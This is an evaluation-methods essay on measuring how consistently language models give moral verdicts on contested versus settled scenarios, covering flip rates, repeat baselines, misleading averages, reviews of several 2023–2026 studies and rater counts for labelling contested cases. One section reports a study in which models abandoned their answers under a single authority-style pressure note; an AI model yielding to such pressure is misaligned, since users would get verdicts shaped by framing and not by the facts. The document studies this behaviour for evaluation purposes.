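# Measuring Language Model Consistency When Norms Are Contested: What Averages Hide and How to Report It

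## What a consistency score measures and what its average leaves out

A language model's consistency is the degree to which its answers stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Evaluators measure it by asking a model the same question more than once, in the same or different words, and counting how often the answers agree. For questions of arithmetic or history, this count supplements an accuracy score. But a question about who was in the wrong in a family quarrel often has no answer key, so consistency is one of the few things an evaluator can measure.

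*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,939 posts. In one, a man tells a Reddit forum that he has often seen his girlfriend of three years suffer debilitating anxiety after drinking caffeine. When she asks for an Earl Grey while he is making tea, he asks whether she is sure and tries to nudge her out of it. She is upset, feels judged, and worries that she could no longer turn to him if she did become anxious. He ends by asking whether he was wrong. Three of the models answered that no one was at fault, and one blamed the girlfriend. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" and left the events unchanged. The three models that had found no one at fault now blamed the man.

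The tea post is a *scenario*, one described situation that an evaluator asks the model to judge. The *verdict* is the category the model's answer falls into. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used five categories (narrator at fault, other party at fault, everyone, no one, no verdict), while many tests use two. The choice of categories affects how many changes an evaluator counts. A move from "no one at fault" to "other party at fault" is a change under the five categories, but not under a scheme that records only whether the narrator is to blame.

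In a *contested* scenario, informed people disagree about the right verdict even when they share the facts. The tea scenario probably qualifies. One reader gives weight to care for a partner who suffers, another to an adult's right to choose her own drink, and no further detail about the afternoon would settle the disagreement. The split among the four models is only a hint that the scenario is contested, since the definition concerns people. In a *settled* scenario, nearly everyone gives the same verdict. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) makes much the same distinction between topics, treating opposition to murder as uncontroversial and opposition to euthanasia as controversial. If people disagree only because the story omits a fact, the scenario is underdescribed, not contested.

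A *variation* is a change to the wording, order, narrator or instructions that the evaluator intends to leave the right verdict unchanged. The new sentence in the tea post is a borderline case, because a man who announces that he did nothing wrong has arguably told the reader something about himself. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva allow that a new verdict may be a reasonable response to such an addition. In a clearer example from their study, a narrator describes an old gaming chair, a gift from an ex who said after the break-up to keep it. The rewritten version replaced "I" with "the main person" and otherwise kept the story's content, yet at least three of the four models changed their verdict.

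Each comparison pairs the verdict before a variation with the verdict after it, and the *flip rate* is the share of comparisons in which the two verdicts differ. Some flips would have happened without the variation, because models usually choose each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different verdicts on different runs. The *repeat baseline* is how often the verdict differs when the evaluator runs exactly the same prompt again. The *excess flip rate* is the flip rate minus the repeat baseline for the same scenarios. Scenarios with a flip rate of 12% and a repeat baseline of 5% have an excess flip rate of 7 percentage points.

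The *protocol* is how evaluators elicit an answer. It covers the instructions, their place in the prompt, the answer options, and whether the verdict comes before or after the explanation. Anyone who changes the story should keep the protocol fixed, or the flip rate will mix the effects of both. A *group* is a set of scenarios that evaluators report separately, such as the settled or the contested ones. An *aggregate score* is the average over all scenarios in a test.

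### Three things that share the name "consistency"

Published consistency scores are hard to interpret partly because researchers do not agree on what "consistency" means. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no common definition. Some researchers defined the term to suit their project, and others left it undefined. For moral judgments, three meanings matter most, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

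In the narrowest sense, a model is consistent if it gives the same answer when the same prompt is repeated. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reserve the word "consistency" for this. Psychologists' older term is test–retest reliability, which Lin (2027) applies to language models in *From Prompts to Constructs*. The result depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of words. At temperature zero, the model takes the most probable word each time and repeats itself almost perfectly. But as Lin points out, the settings under which a model looks most reliable may be the least representative of ordinary use. Strong models can also be inconsistent. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) covers nine frontier models on three scenarios, and on one of these, set in financial technology,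 six of the nine gave opposite verdicts to the same prompt about half the time. Three scenarios are far too few to rank models, and the paper offers its scores only to illustrate a method, but they do show that the baseline rate of disagreement between repeats can be large.

Consistency can also mean, more broadly, that a model gives the same answer when the same content is reworded. Rabanser and colleagues classify this as "robustness", Lin as parallel-forms reliability, and Moore and colleagues as paraphrase consistency. To score it, Rabanser and colleagues divide the model's accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals and cap the ratio at 1. That works when somebody can check whether the agent completed the task. A contested scenario has no agreed right answer, so neither accuracy can be calculated. The flip rate can still be computed because it needs only the model's verdicts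 on the two wordings.

In the most demanding sense, a model is consistent if it applies the same principle to different but related cases. One test is whether a model that excuses the man with the tea because he meant well also excuses a woman who hides her husband's cigarettes. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested three small open models for this kind of coherence. Taking one school of moral philosophy at a time (deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics), they wrote three closely related questions about one underlying situation. They translated the three replies into formal logic with the help of Gemini-driven agents and human annotators, then checked each pair for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the school and the scenario. These figures are coarse because three replies yield only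 three pairs. An error in translating a reply into logic could also be mistaken for a contradiction in the model's reasoning.

Consistency across related cases is also harder to judge than consistency under rewording, because the cases differ and may call for different verdicts. Moore and colleagues, who measured agreement across questions on one topic, note that a person might oppose euthanasia morally without wanting it to be illegal. A flip rate therefore measures consistency under rewording, with repetition as its baseline, and is not evidence that a model holds to a principle from one case to the next.

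A high flip rate is a reason to distrust a single verdict, but a low one is not evidence that the verdicts are good. A model that answers "not at fault" to every scenario has a flip rate of zero. Lin illustrates the general point with a clinical thermometer, which gives the same maximum reading every time it is put in boiling water and so doesn't show how hot the water is.

Two evaluators can measure the same thing correctly and still publish different consistency scores, so readers need to know the formulas to compare them. The simplest score is one minus the flip rate, so a model whose verdict differs in 9.3% of repeated pairs scores 90.7%. Rabanser and colleagues take each task's success rate *p* over repeated runs and average (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. A task that always or never succeeds gets 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. If *p* is instead the probability of one verdict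 out of two, two independent runs differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so their formula equals one minus *twice* the flip rate, and the same model scores 81.4%.

### How an average dilutes instability

Whatever the formula, evaluators usually finish by averaging, as Novikova and colleagues found. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* shows the practice at its most compact. For that 2026 study, the researchers put ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios to five recent model families, with and without extended reasoning, and counted how often the verdict survived. Every score fell between 0.90 and 1.00, which the study describes as high robustness. With ten pairs, 0.90 means that one pair flipped. Whether that pair was an easy case or the hardest of the ten is what somebody relying on the model would want to know, and the score carries no trace of it. (The sample is also tiny, and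 the study itself puts the uncertainty at about 0.20 either way.)

A larger sample reduces the uncertainty in an average consistency score but doesn't recover the detail that averaging leaves out. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 scenarios, 850 are settled and 150 are contested, and the evaluator tries ten variations of each. Model A flips in 3% of comparisons on settled scenarios and in 45% on contested ones.

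- The settled scenarios give 8,500 comparisons and 255 flips.
- The contested scenarios give 1,500 comparisons and 675 flips.
- Together that is 930 flips in 10,000 comparisons, an average flip rate of 9.3%.

This is a consistency score of 90.7%, but 675 of the 930 flips, about 73%, come from 15% of the scenarios. On those scenarios, using the verdict after a rewording to guess the verdict before it is not much better than tossing a coin, at least when there are two verdicts to choose from.

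A hypothetical Model B that flips in 9.3% of comparisons on both settled and contested scenarios would get the same score as Model A but behave differently in use. If someone asks about a settled matter and rephrases the question once, the chance of a different verdict is 3% with Model A and 9.3% with Model B. On a contested matter, the chance is 45% with Model A and still 9.3% with Model B. Rabanser and colleagues make a parallel complaint about accuracy, which does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

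Even a reader who knows that 15% of the scenarios are contested can infer very little from the average about how often those scenarios flip. An average of 9.3% is compatible with any contested flip rate from zero, if the settled scenarios flip 10.9% of the time, to 62%, if the settled ones never flip. The range widens as the contested group shrinks. In a test with only 5% contested scenarios, every contested comparison could flip and the average would still be 9.3% if the settled scenarios flipped about 4.5% of the time.

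This would matter little if flips were spread evenly, as in Model B, but there is some reason to expect that they aren't. Moore and colleagues found that the models they tested were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. The 45% and 3% figures are not an estimate of the gap in real models, which has to be measured.

### The score depends on the mix of scenarios

The arithmetic has a second consequence, which matters to anyone comparing published figures. Write *c* for the contested share of the test. Then

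average flip rate = (1 − *c*) × settled flip rate + *c* × contested flip rate.

For Model A, the average is 3% plus 42 percentage points times *c*. Increasing the share of contested scenarios in the test by 10 percentage points raises this average by 4.2 points, even if the model doesn't change.

| Contested share of the test | Model A, average flip rate | Model B, average flip rate | Share of Model A's flips that are on contested scenarios |
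|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1% | 9.3% | 44% |
| 15% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 73% |
| 50% | 24.0% | 9.3% | 94% |

An evaluator using the 5% test would conclude that Model A is the steadier of the two, while one using the 50% test would conclude that it is much less steady, and both would have measured correctly. Averages from tests with different mixes therefore cannot be compared. If one laboratory reports an average of 5% and another reports 24%, they may be describing the same model. The mix is not always chosen deliberately. In a test drawn from an internet forum, it depends on what people happened to post there, and in one written by researchers, it depends on which dilemmas they found interesting.

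Average scores on ordinary capability benchmarks have the same problem. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that a different selection or difficulty of items changes the percentage correct even when the model's ability is the same. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), researchers assembled test sets of 1,000 questions in four ways, from plain random sampling to copying the subject distribution of two well-known evaluations, and repeated the simulation 100 times. Scores and rankings changed with the composition of the test set, and sometimes the preference between two models reversed. These results concern accuracy, but the same arithmetic applies to an average of flips.

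An average can also mislead if an evaluator compares only overall totals before and after a change, because movements in opposite directions cancel. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) found that adding irrelevant text left benchmark accuracy nearly unchanged, even though accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others. An average can mislead, too, when one verdict dominates a test, because two sets of answers will then agree often by chance alone.

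### When an average is still useful

An average is useful when the mix of scenarios is fixed and matches the intended use. Suppose an advice service knows from its records that about 15% of the questions it receives are contested. If the invented test resembles those questions, 9.3% is a fair forecast of how often a reworded question will get a different verdict, and the operator can plan for that many complaints. But the evaluator has to justify the claim that the test resembles the service's questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two quantities that evaluators often conflate. The trade publication ExecutiveGov explains that "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, while "generalized accuracy" is an estimate for the broader population of similar questions.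 Similarly, a flip rate averaged over 1,000 scenarios describes those scenarios, and it applies to the service's future questions only to the extent that the scenarios are a fair sample of them.

When the mix of settled and contested questions in use is unknown or differs from the test's, the group rates are more useful than the average. A counselling line that expects 30% of its questions to be contested can use Model A's rates, 3% on settled scenarios and 45% on contested ones, to calculate an average of 15.6%. It could not calculate this from the test average of 9.3% alone. The calculation assumes that the rates for the test's settled and contested scenarios also apply to the line's own, which is a weaker assumption than that the whole mix carries over.

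Tracking one model over time on one test is the other sound use. The mix of scenarios stays constant, so if the protocol does too, a change in the average beyond sampling noise must come from the model. This matters because developers update models without changing their names, and Lin warns that evidence of reliability expires with each new version. A jump from 9.3% to 14% after an update is a good reason to investigate. An unchanged average is weaker evidence that the model's consistency stayed the same. If Model A's flip rate rose from 3% to 5% on settled scenarios and fell from 45% to about 34% on contested ones, the average would still be 9.3%.

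## Where verdicts change: the evidence so far

In most of the tests described below, a model's verdict changed more often in hard cases than in easy ones. The size of the difference varied, partly because the researchers identified hard cases in different ways: by a label from another language model, by how they wrote the scenario, or by the tested model's own wavering. None of the five studies measured how much people disagreed about the verdict in each scenario, so they provide only indirect evidence about contested scenarios.

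### Ambiguous scenarios in the tests of 2023 and 2024

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced MoralChoice, a collection of scenarios that each offer two actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian, while in the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios both are objectionable. In one high-ambiguity scenario, a dying mother in constant pain asks her child to help her end her life.

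The researchers built the two sets differently. For the easy one, GPT-4 wrote 1,142 scenarios, three paid annotators judged whether one action was clearly preferable in each, and the researchers dropped those that the majority found ambiguous. For the hard one, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand, ten for each of ten common moral rules, expanded them to 2,000 with an older OpenAI model, and removed duplicates and incoherent texts. The label "high ambiguity" is therefore based on how they constructed the scenarios, and any difference between the sets could also reflect these different writing methods.

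Scherrer and colleagues put each scenario to 28 models in six forms (three ways of phrasing the question, each with the options in two orders) and sampled several answers to every form. They kept two quantities apart. Uncertainty is the average entropy of the answers within one form. It is 0 if the model always chooses the same action and 1 if it divides its answers evenly. Consistency is 1 minus the average divergence between the answers to one form and the answers to all six pooled. The two are linked by an identity:

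entropy of the pooled answers = uncertainty within a form + (1 − consistency).

A model that answers at random and a model that always picks the first option both choose each action half the time, so their pooled answers have the same entropy of 1. But only the model that picks the first option is sensitive to the form of the question. It scores 0 on both uncertainty and consistency, while the random model scores 1 on both.

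On the hard scenarios, most models became more uncertain, but their consistency across forms barely changed. This suggests that ambiguity mainly raised the repeat baseline for flip rates and had little effect on the excess. Some of the largest models then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, still had clear preferences in most hard scenarios, choosing one action about 80% of the time on average.

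A year later, Zhou, Guo and colleagues used the same scenarios in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* and reported a large gap in consistency between the easy and hard ones. They swapped the texts of the two options, their letters, or the whole lines, and counted how often a model still chose the same action. The average over 12 models was 84.8% in the easy scenarios and 60.7% in the hard ones, or flip rates of about 15% and 39%.

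The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because the studies used mostly different models and also read answers differently. Zhou and colleagues took the single most probable option instead of sampling. Suppose a model gives one action a probability of 52% and the other 48%, and reversing the order of the options swaps these probabilities. The most probable answer flips, yet the consistency measure of Scherrer and colleagues falls by only about 0.001. Because a tiny shift can change the verdict when a model is almost evenly divided, the flip rate at temperature zero can be much higher in hard scenarios even if rewording moves the underlying probabilities no further there than in easy ones.

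Some of the scores in the 2024 study also have little to do with morality. Llama-2-13b tended to choose option B in the hard scenarios, whatever action it described. When the researchers moved whole lines, each action kept its letter, so the model appeared 90.0% consistent in hard scenarios and only 32.5% in easy ones. Hard scenarios were more consistent than easy ones in four of the 36 combinations of model and exchange. The cleaner evidence comes from Mixtral-8x7B and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which showed little preference for a letter or a position. Exchanging the option texts changed their verdicts in 12.4% and 14.3% of hard scenarios, but in only 0.1% and 0.6% of easy ones.

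Moore and colleagues measured consistency by topic. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while GPT-4o, which had the smallest gap, was about 17% more consistent on uncontroversial topics. Both figures compare answers to different questions on the same topic, so part of the gap may be legitimate, but the researchers also found lower consistency on controversial topics when they compared answers to paraphrases of a single question. GPT-4 classified the topics, and ratings from 562 annotators broadly supported its classification. They rated the questions it labeled controversial as significantly more controversial than the rest.

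The controversial label predicts much less about a single topic. Women's rights and euthanasia were both on the controversial list for the United States. On an inconsistency scale where a complete reversal between two answers scores about 0.46, Llama 3 averaged 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. Its base model, which hasn't had the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant, scored roughly 0.1 and 0.2. Base models were about equally consistent across topics, whereas chat models, like the study's human participants, were consistent on some topics and inconsistent on others. Chat training may therefore cause some of the concentration of inconsistency in particular topics, but Moore and colleagues had no access to the training data and leave the cause open.

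### Eleven variations on Reddit posts

The study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, published in March 2026, is much larger, and its scenarios come from people describing their own lives. The 2,939 posts date from January to March 2025, a period chosen to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged the rewritten posts, giving 129,156 verdicts. Of these, 12.4% differed from the same model's majority verdict over three runs of the original post.

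The variations fall into three families. Surface edits remove a sentence, or change or add a trivial detail, such as a remark about unusually warm weather. Persuasion cues add or replace a sentence, for example with a claim that most people thought the narrator had overreacted. Point-of-view changes retell the post in the first or third person without the forum's vocabulary. The table gives the flip rates for each family and for two protocol changes discussed below.

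| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original post: three runs not unanimous | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Surface edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Persuasion cues | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Protocol: explanation before verdict | 21.0% | 13.0% | 27.0% | 30.0% | 22.8% |
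| Protocol: instructions in system message | 39.0% | 11.0% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 22.5% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond the models' ordinary noise, because the 7.5% flip rate lies within the range of the first row. The two measures are not directly comparable, because that row gives the share of posts on which three runs were not unanimous, whereas a flip rate compares two verdicts. When three runs split two to one, only two of the three possible pairs disagree, so a non-unanimous share of 8.3% corresponds to a repeat baseline of roughly 5.5%. The mismatch is clearest for DeepSeek V3, whose figures, taken at face value, would mean that editing a post made its verdicts more stable than leaving the post alone. With a baseline of 5.5%, the excess flip rate is about 2 percentage points for surface edits, 5 for persuasion cues and 19 for point of view.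 The true excess is probably a little higher, since a majority verdict varies less than a single run when used as the reference.

The point-of-view result has a different weakness, because the protocol changed along with the retelling. When the models judged an original post, the prompt named the subreddit and offered its acronyms as answers. When they judged a retold post, the prompt described an ethical dilemma and offered labels such as "at fault". In one first-person example, the only change shown is from "AITA" (the forum's abbreviation for "Am I the asshole") to "Am I at fault". First-person versions keep the narrator's voice, yet they flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for third-person versions. The 6-point difference is a better guide to the effect of removing the narrator's voice than the headline figure of 24.3%.

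A new verdict after a persuasion cue may be a reasonable response to the added sentence, as with the tea post. Social blame cues raised the share of "narrator at fault" verdicts by 4.3 percentage points. Self-justification cues, like the one in the tea post, raised it by 1.9 points, although the researchers wrote them to push blame towards the other party.

Flips also differ in how much they matter to the person asking. Across all 11 variations, 58% of flips reversed whether the narrator was to blame, and the rest moved between neighbouring verdicts such as "narrator at fault" and "everyone at fault". GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-72B had similar flip rates, about 12% and 13% when the family rates are weighted by the number of variations in each. But only 28% of GPT-4.1's flips were reversals, compared with 78% of Qwen's. The verdict on whether the narrator was to blame therefore reversed in about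 3% of comparisons with GPT-4.1 and 10% with Qwen.

### Which first verdicts flipped most often

The evidence in this study that flips are concentrated in certain cases comes mainly from sorting the posts by a model's verdict before the change. When the first verdict was "no one at fault", 54.0% of verdicts flipped. The rate was 50.6% for "everyone at fault", 29.8% for "narrator at fault" and 8.9% for "other party at fault". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take this as a sign that verdicts blaming everyone or no one mark genuinely ambiguous cases.

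These four percentages cannot all describe the same comparisons as the overall rate of 12.4%. "Other party at fault" made up 55.6% of the first verdicts. Even if every remaining verdict had flipped at only 29.8%, the lowest of the other three rates, the overall rate would be about 18%. The 29.8% rate for "narrator at fault" verdicts also doesn't match its components. These verdicts flipped about 9% of the time under each of surface edits and persuasion cues, and 42.3% of the time under changes of point of view. Weighted by the number of variations in each family (three, six and two, respectively), the average is 15%.

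In its discussion of the tea post, the study gives a second figure for "no one at fault", an "overall flip rate" of 30.2%, without explaining why it differs from 54.0%. The lower figure fits the study's other figures better. For the average to be 12.4%, verdicts other than "other party at fault" would have to flip about 17% of the time, which is plausible if "narrator at fault" flips at 15% and the rarer "no one at fault" at 30%. The order of the four verdicts may well be right, but the percentages are not reliable enough to reuse without recalculating them from the data.

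Rare verdicts can also be expected to look unstable for a statistical reason. Suppose a model answers "other party at fault" on 95% of runs in each of 900 scenarios, and "no one at fault" on 95% of runs in each of another 100. Every scenario is then equally stable. On the first run, "no one at fault" comes up 140 times, 95 times in the group of 100 scenarios and 45 times by chance in the group of 900. On the next run, nearly all of those 45 revert to the common verdict, so 34% of the "no one at fault" verdicts change, compared with 5.5% of the "other party at fault" verdicts.

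Van Nuenen and Sachdeva reduced this effect by using the majority of three runs as the reference. In the example, that narrows the contrast to about 11% against 5%, even with noise about as high as that of DeepSeek V3, the least steady of the four models. Random drift alone is therefore unlikely to produce a gap as wide as 54.0% against 8.9%, or 30.2% against 8.9%, but it could account for part of the gap. The researchers say that flips went mostly towards "other party at fault" because that verdict was the most common, and they note in an appendix that many flips brought an outlying model into line with the others. A repeat baseline for each first verdict would show how much of the gap drift explains, but the study and its appendices give the baseline only by model.

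In a separate analysis that did not sort posts by verdict, the researchers ran each model 15 times on each of 200 posts and measured how widely its verdicts spread over the five categories. They used the first run as the reference for counting flips and the other 14 to measure the spread, so that one unusual run could not affect both. Posts with more spread flipped more often in all four models. The correlations in the body of the paper run from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, but the abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71, and the paper does not reconcile the two ranges. The lower range is safer to cite because the researchers explain how they obtained it. At those correlations, a model's spread accounts for between 5% and 24% of the variation in flip rates from post to post. Spread therefore helps predict flips, but an evaluator who relied on it to find the fragile posts would miss many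 of them.

The spread is also a property of the model, and it need not match how much people disagree. A model's verdicts can vary on a question where people agree, perhaps because the post is long or badly written, and stay the same on one that deeply divides them. The analysis shows that instability under repetition is associated with instability under rewording, but not that either is associated with human disagreement.

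### Changing the instructions

The last two rows of the table come from a smaller experiment on the protocol. The researchers either asked for the explanation before the verdict or moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where a developer normally sets a model's behaviour. On 100 unaltered posts and four models, each change flipped between 22% and 23% of verdicts relative to the original protocol. The two altered protocols produced different verdicts in 28.0% of cases.

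GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when the prompt was simply repeated, giving almost identical verdicts each time, but 39% of its verdicts changed when the instructions moved to the system message. With 100 posts per model, that figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way, which is still far above the rate of change when the prompt was repeated.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol matters more than any change to the story. For the structured protocols, the evidence does not quite support this, because the two experiments used different mixes of posts. The protocol experiment sampled equally from the four main verdicts, as given by GPT-4.1. "Other party at fault", the most stable verdict, therefore made up about a quarter of that sample, compared with more than half of the full set. This would raise the flip rate whatever the researchers changed. On the full set,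 changes of point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts.

In another test, the models received the post with no instructions. Between 51% and 55% of verdicts then differed from those under the structured protocols. Part of that difference is measurement error, because the models replied with free-form advice and GPT-4.1-mini had to infer a verdict from it. In a check on 59 replies, its choice among the five categories matched those of two human raters only 47.5% and 55.9% of the time, while the raters matched each other 67.8% of the time. The classifier did much better at judging whether a reply blamed the narrator, so measurement error is less likely to explain why "narrator at fault" fell from 38.2% of verdicts under the original protocol to 9.2% without instructions. Many users type in their story and ask nothing more specific, so they may rarely see the blame that a structured test elicits.

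On the same sample of 1,200 texts, the researchers tested four models trained to reason at length before answering. Two allow a fair comparison because each shares a base with a model in the main study, and both were slightly more consistent than that model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured protocols in 69.2% of cases with extended thinking and 67.8% without. DeepSeek R1 did so in 61.3% of cases, compared with 58.6% for DeepSeek V3. OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 78.4%, compared with 58.9% for GPT-4.1, but these two models differ in more than their reasoning.

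The reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer, also hint that some scenarios are inherently harder. When models re-checked their conclusions under all three protocols, the verdicts agreed in 37.9% of cases, compared with 76.2% when they never re-checked. If one model re-checked itself on a scenario, the others did so 85.2% of the time, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that the scenario triggers the re-checking. That inference depends on how common re-checking is, and the paper gives two figures, 45.8% of traces in the main text and 85.6% in an appendix. If the appendix is right, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 85.2%.

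### Pressure on answers that models agree on

Kim and Flanigan (2026) report in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* that models often change their verdicts under pressure, even in easy cases. They converted 2,000 items from ETHICS, an established benchmark of moral judgments, into questions with options A and B. Nine models answered the questions, first without a note and then with one claiming, for example, that leading experts considered one option the only correct answer. Models that had initially chosen the benchmark's answer abandoned it 37.1% of the time when the strongest notes favored the other option.

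When the researchers then kept only the items on which at least seven of the nine models had agreed before any pressure, the flip rate fell to 34.3%. Their case counts imply a rate of about 43% for the items they left out. Flips were thus somewhat more common where the models disagreed, but more than 60% of all flips still came from the items with broad agreement, so an evaluator who looked only at the disputed items would have missed most of them.

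Confidence was an even worse guide to which moral answers would change. Among moral answers given a probability above 0.9, 41.2% changed, compared with 19.6% of those below 0.5. Factual answers followed the expected pattern, with the share that changed falling from 57.7% for the least confident answers to 19.3% for the most confident. The moral result pools seven models of very different sizes, and it could arise because the less confident models changed their answers least. The smallest of the nine, Llama-3.2-1B, changed its answer in only 11.5% of moral cases. Still, the moral result is the opposite of what the link between spread and flips in the Reddit study would suggest.

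How far this counts against concentration depends on whether the items with broad agreement were really settled, and they may not have been. Before any pressure, the models matched the ETHICS labels 50.3% of the time, no better than chance, and GPT-4o matched them 48.6% of the time. On the items where seven or more models agreed, their answers matched the labels 51% of the time. The researchers had placed the benchmark's answer under A and B equally often, so a shared preference for one letter could produce agreement that is right half the time. A preference of this kind distorted some of the scores of Zhou and colleagues. Converting the items into A/B questions may also have removed something the models needed. Either way, agreement among these models is poor evidence that people would agree.

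The same problem affects the paper's main claim that models yield to helpful and misleading pressure at nearly equal rates on moral questions (36.8% and 37.1%). If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, the division into helpful and misleading pressure is arbitrary, and equal rates follow automatically. The paper also states that all nine models changed their moral answers more often than their factual ones, but its table shows the reverse for two of the Llama models. These problems do not undermine the size of the effect. A single sentence appealing to authority changed more than a third of the moral answers, and prompting the models to reason briefly first raised the rate from 37.1% to 50.7%.

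This kind of pressure is cruder than a change of wording, since it includes the answer the model is supposed to give. A scenario could easily be stable under paraphrase but unstable under pressure, so showing that flips are concentrated under one kind of variation doesn't show that they are concentrated under the other.

### What the five studies establish, and for which models

The studies give good reason to expect that rewording and reordering will flip some verdicts more often than others. Moore and colleagues found this unevenness across topics, Zhou and colleagues in 32 of their 36 comparisons, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva in the posts on which a model's verdict changed. The gap ranges from modest to more than twentyfold, depending on the model and the measure, so no single ratio can be applied to a new test.

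It is much less clear how large the gap would be if measured as an excess flip rate. Zhou and colleagues avoided sampling noise by taking the most probable answer, but that method magnifies small shifts in near-even cases. Only Scherrer and colleagues measured variation within one form and variation across forms separately for easy and hard scenarios. They found that easy and hard scenarios differed mostly in the variation within one form. If that holds for newer models, much of the extra instability in hard cases would appear even without rewording.

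The evidence is also old for this field. The newest models in the five studies, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, came out in April 2025, and Kim and Flanigan still tested GPT-4o in a June 2026 paper. The two studies of more recent models described earlier are too small to divide into settled and contested groups. An evaluator testing a model released since April 2025 therefore has a reasonable hypothesis about where its verdicts will change, but no rates for the two groups from models that recent.

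## Deciding which scenarios are contested

To measure those rates, an evaluator has to list the contested scenarios before seeing how often the model's verdicts change. In almost any test, some cluster of scenarios will have a high flip rate by chance, and an evaluator who looks for one afterwards can usually find a reason to call it contested.

Alam (2026) nearly made this kind of mistake in *What the Window Does Not Contain*. Twelve model configurations answered eight categories of questions about venture-financing documents, 20 times each. In the median configuration, the least stable category was 2.64 times as unstable as the average. But Alam had used the same answers to pick the least stable category and to score it. A more cautious comparison used the highest lower bound for any category and the upper bound for the average. It found no configuration with a category that was clearly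 less stable than average, and Alam dropped the claim.

The simplest protection is to save the group labels in a dated file before first running the tested model. The labels can come from people, the test's authors, a panel of other models, the tested model itself, or conflicts in a written set of rules.

### Asking people

The most direct way to find out whether people disagree is to ask them. Raters read the scenario and choose among the same verdicts as the model, and the evaluator records the share who chose the most common one. That share is far less precise than it looks. Suppose 7 of 12 raters say "at fault" and 5 say "not at fault". The observed share *p* is 58%. With *n* raters and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson method, a standard formula for small samples, gives a 95% interval of

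(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 0.56 ± 0.24,

or 32% to 81%. The population these raters come from could favour "at fault" by four to one, be evenly divided, or lean two to one the other way. If 100 raters split 58–42, the interval is 48% to 67%, which at least rules out a lopsided majority.

Labeling errors also make flips look less concentrated in contested scenarios than they are. Model A, the hypothetical model from earlier, has a flip rate of 3% on its 850 settled scenarios and 45% on its 150 contested ones. The table compares two rating schemes, assuming that 95% of people agree on each settled scenario and 70% on each contested one.

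| | 3 raters per scenario | 20 raters per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for "settled" | all 3 agree | at least 18 agree |
| Rule for "contested" | anyone dissents | at most 15 agree |
| Scenarios labelled contested | 216 | 117 |
| Of these, really settled | 121 | 2 |
| Scenarios left between the groups | 0 | 92 |
| Flip rate in the "settled" group | 6% | 3% |
| Flip rate in the "contested" group | 21% | 44% |

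With three raters, most scenarios labeled "contested" are settled ones on which one rater happened to dissent, and the measured flip rate for contested scenarios is less than half the true rate.

AI researchers usually collect three to five ratings per example and take the majority, according to the news site The Decoder. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) excludes items with only three ratings, because a single dissenting rater may have clicked the wrong button. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) recommends 20 raters per item for estimating how polarised raters are, which is close to deciding whether a scenario is contested. It finds that adding more improves the estimate only slightly.

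Larger numbers come from research on a different problem, how to tell reliably whether one model scores better than another. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) concludes that even 5 to 10 responses per item are too few for many common metrics. The 2024 version of that paper adds that, with a fixed budget, it can be better to collect up to 100 responses on fewer items. The required number also rises if the analysis accounts for each rater's habits across items, from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026). Twenty is therefore a reasonable minimum for sorting scenarios into groups, but it leaves the split on any single scenario uncertain.

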